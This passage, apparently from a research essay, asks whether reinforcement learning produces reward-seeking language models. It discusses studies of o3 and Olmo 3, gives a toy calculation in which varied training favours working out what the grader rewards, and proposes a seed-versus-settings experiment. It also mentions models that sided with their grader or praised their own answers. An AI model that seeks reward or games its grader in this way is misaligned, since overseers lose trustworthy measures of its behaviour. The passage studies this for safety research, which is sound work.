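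The tendency may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so both results could be right. The size of the trend in o3 also varied between tests, and the artificial documents may have favored one authority in ways the researchers didn't notice.

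### Varied training and general strategies

One reason to expect reward-seeking is that it works in many environments. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) describes mathematically which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Its framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

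Training in more varied environments can favor a general strategy over local tricks. Suppose each success multiplies the weight of every strategy that contributed to it by 1.01. Each local trick works in only one environment, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards succeeds in all of them but starts with a thousandth of a trick's weight. After 1,000 successes in a single environment, both have grown by the same factor, so the trick keeps its lead. If the successes are spread evenly over ten environments, each trick grows only 2.7-fold, while the general strategy grows about 21,000-fold and ends with nearly eight times the weight of any trick. *Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a more detailed toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start.

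My calculation would overestimate a strategy that the model seldom tries, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model does. The research group Geodesic emphasizes this in a toy model of how the starting model affects reinforcement learning, where strategies that are already common gain the most. Variety also favors useful general skills, such as arithmetic and careful reasoning, as well as reward-seeking.

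In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a motivation becomes more likely if it leads to behavior that training reinforces, but its final likelihood also depends on how likely it was beforehand. This resembles Bayesian odds, where the prior determines which solution is more likely when the data favor neither. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that training would reinforce equally. If so, varied training might make a model likely to learn one of these motivations without determining which one.

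### A test that separates seeds from settings

The competing claims about randomness predict different patterns of variation, which researchers could measure by training several networks under each of many settings. The test would go as follows:

1. Choose the settings in advance, such as depth, weight decay, optimizer and pretraining data.
2. Train at least ten networks per setting, varying the starting weights and the data order separately.
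3. Compare the networks at the same training loss, and report how many failed to reach it.
4. Score each network on inputs where the goals conflict, for example by how often it follows one of two rules.

The variance of the scores then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of the setting averages + average variance within settings

The variance between settings and the variance within them both need a correction. Suppose the average scores for the settings have a variance of 0.050, and scores within a setting have a variance of 0.040. With ten networks per setting, chance adds 0.040/10 = 0.004 to the variance of the averages, leaving 0.046 for the settings. If the limited number of test inputs accounts for 0.0025 of the variance within settings, 0.0375 remains for the seeds. The settings then explain 55% of the variance that isn't measurement error. This share depends on which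 settings the researchers chose. A wider range of weight decay, for example, would raise this share.

Individual scores matter as well as the average for a setting, because ten networks that each follow a rule half the time have the same average as five that always follow it and five that never do.

Researchers could use the same networks to test the other three claims. To test predictability, they would predict the scores for held-out settings. To test whether complexity is informative, they would estimate each network's learning coefficient and see whether it improves those predictions. To test equal likelihood, they would have to say in advance what they are counting, such as rules or volumes of weight space, and compare observed frequencies with that count.

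Some existing experiments come close to this design. Li and colleagues' bracket study trained 15 networks for each of 18 settings, but didn't match their training losses. Brown and Young's maze study lacks repeated seeds. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small language model 60 times using its ratings of its own answers as the reward, with 30 seeds for each of two ways of asking for those ratings.

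All of Zhong's runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the results ranged from a model that claimed human-like feelings to one that praised its own answers as perfect. This range doesn't measure how much behavior can vary under a fixed reward, because each model helped determine its own reward. Repeating the experiment with one unchanging grader would fix this, and a 2-billion-weight model is small enough to make that practical. Højmark and colleagues had only one o3 run to study, so nobody knows whether a second run would have produced a model that sided with its grader as strongly.
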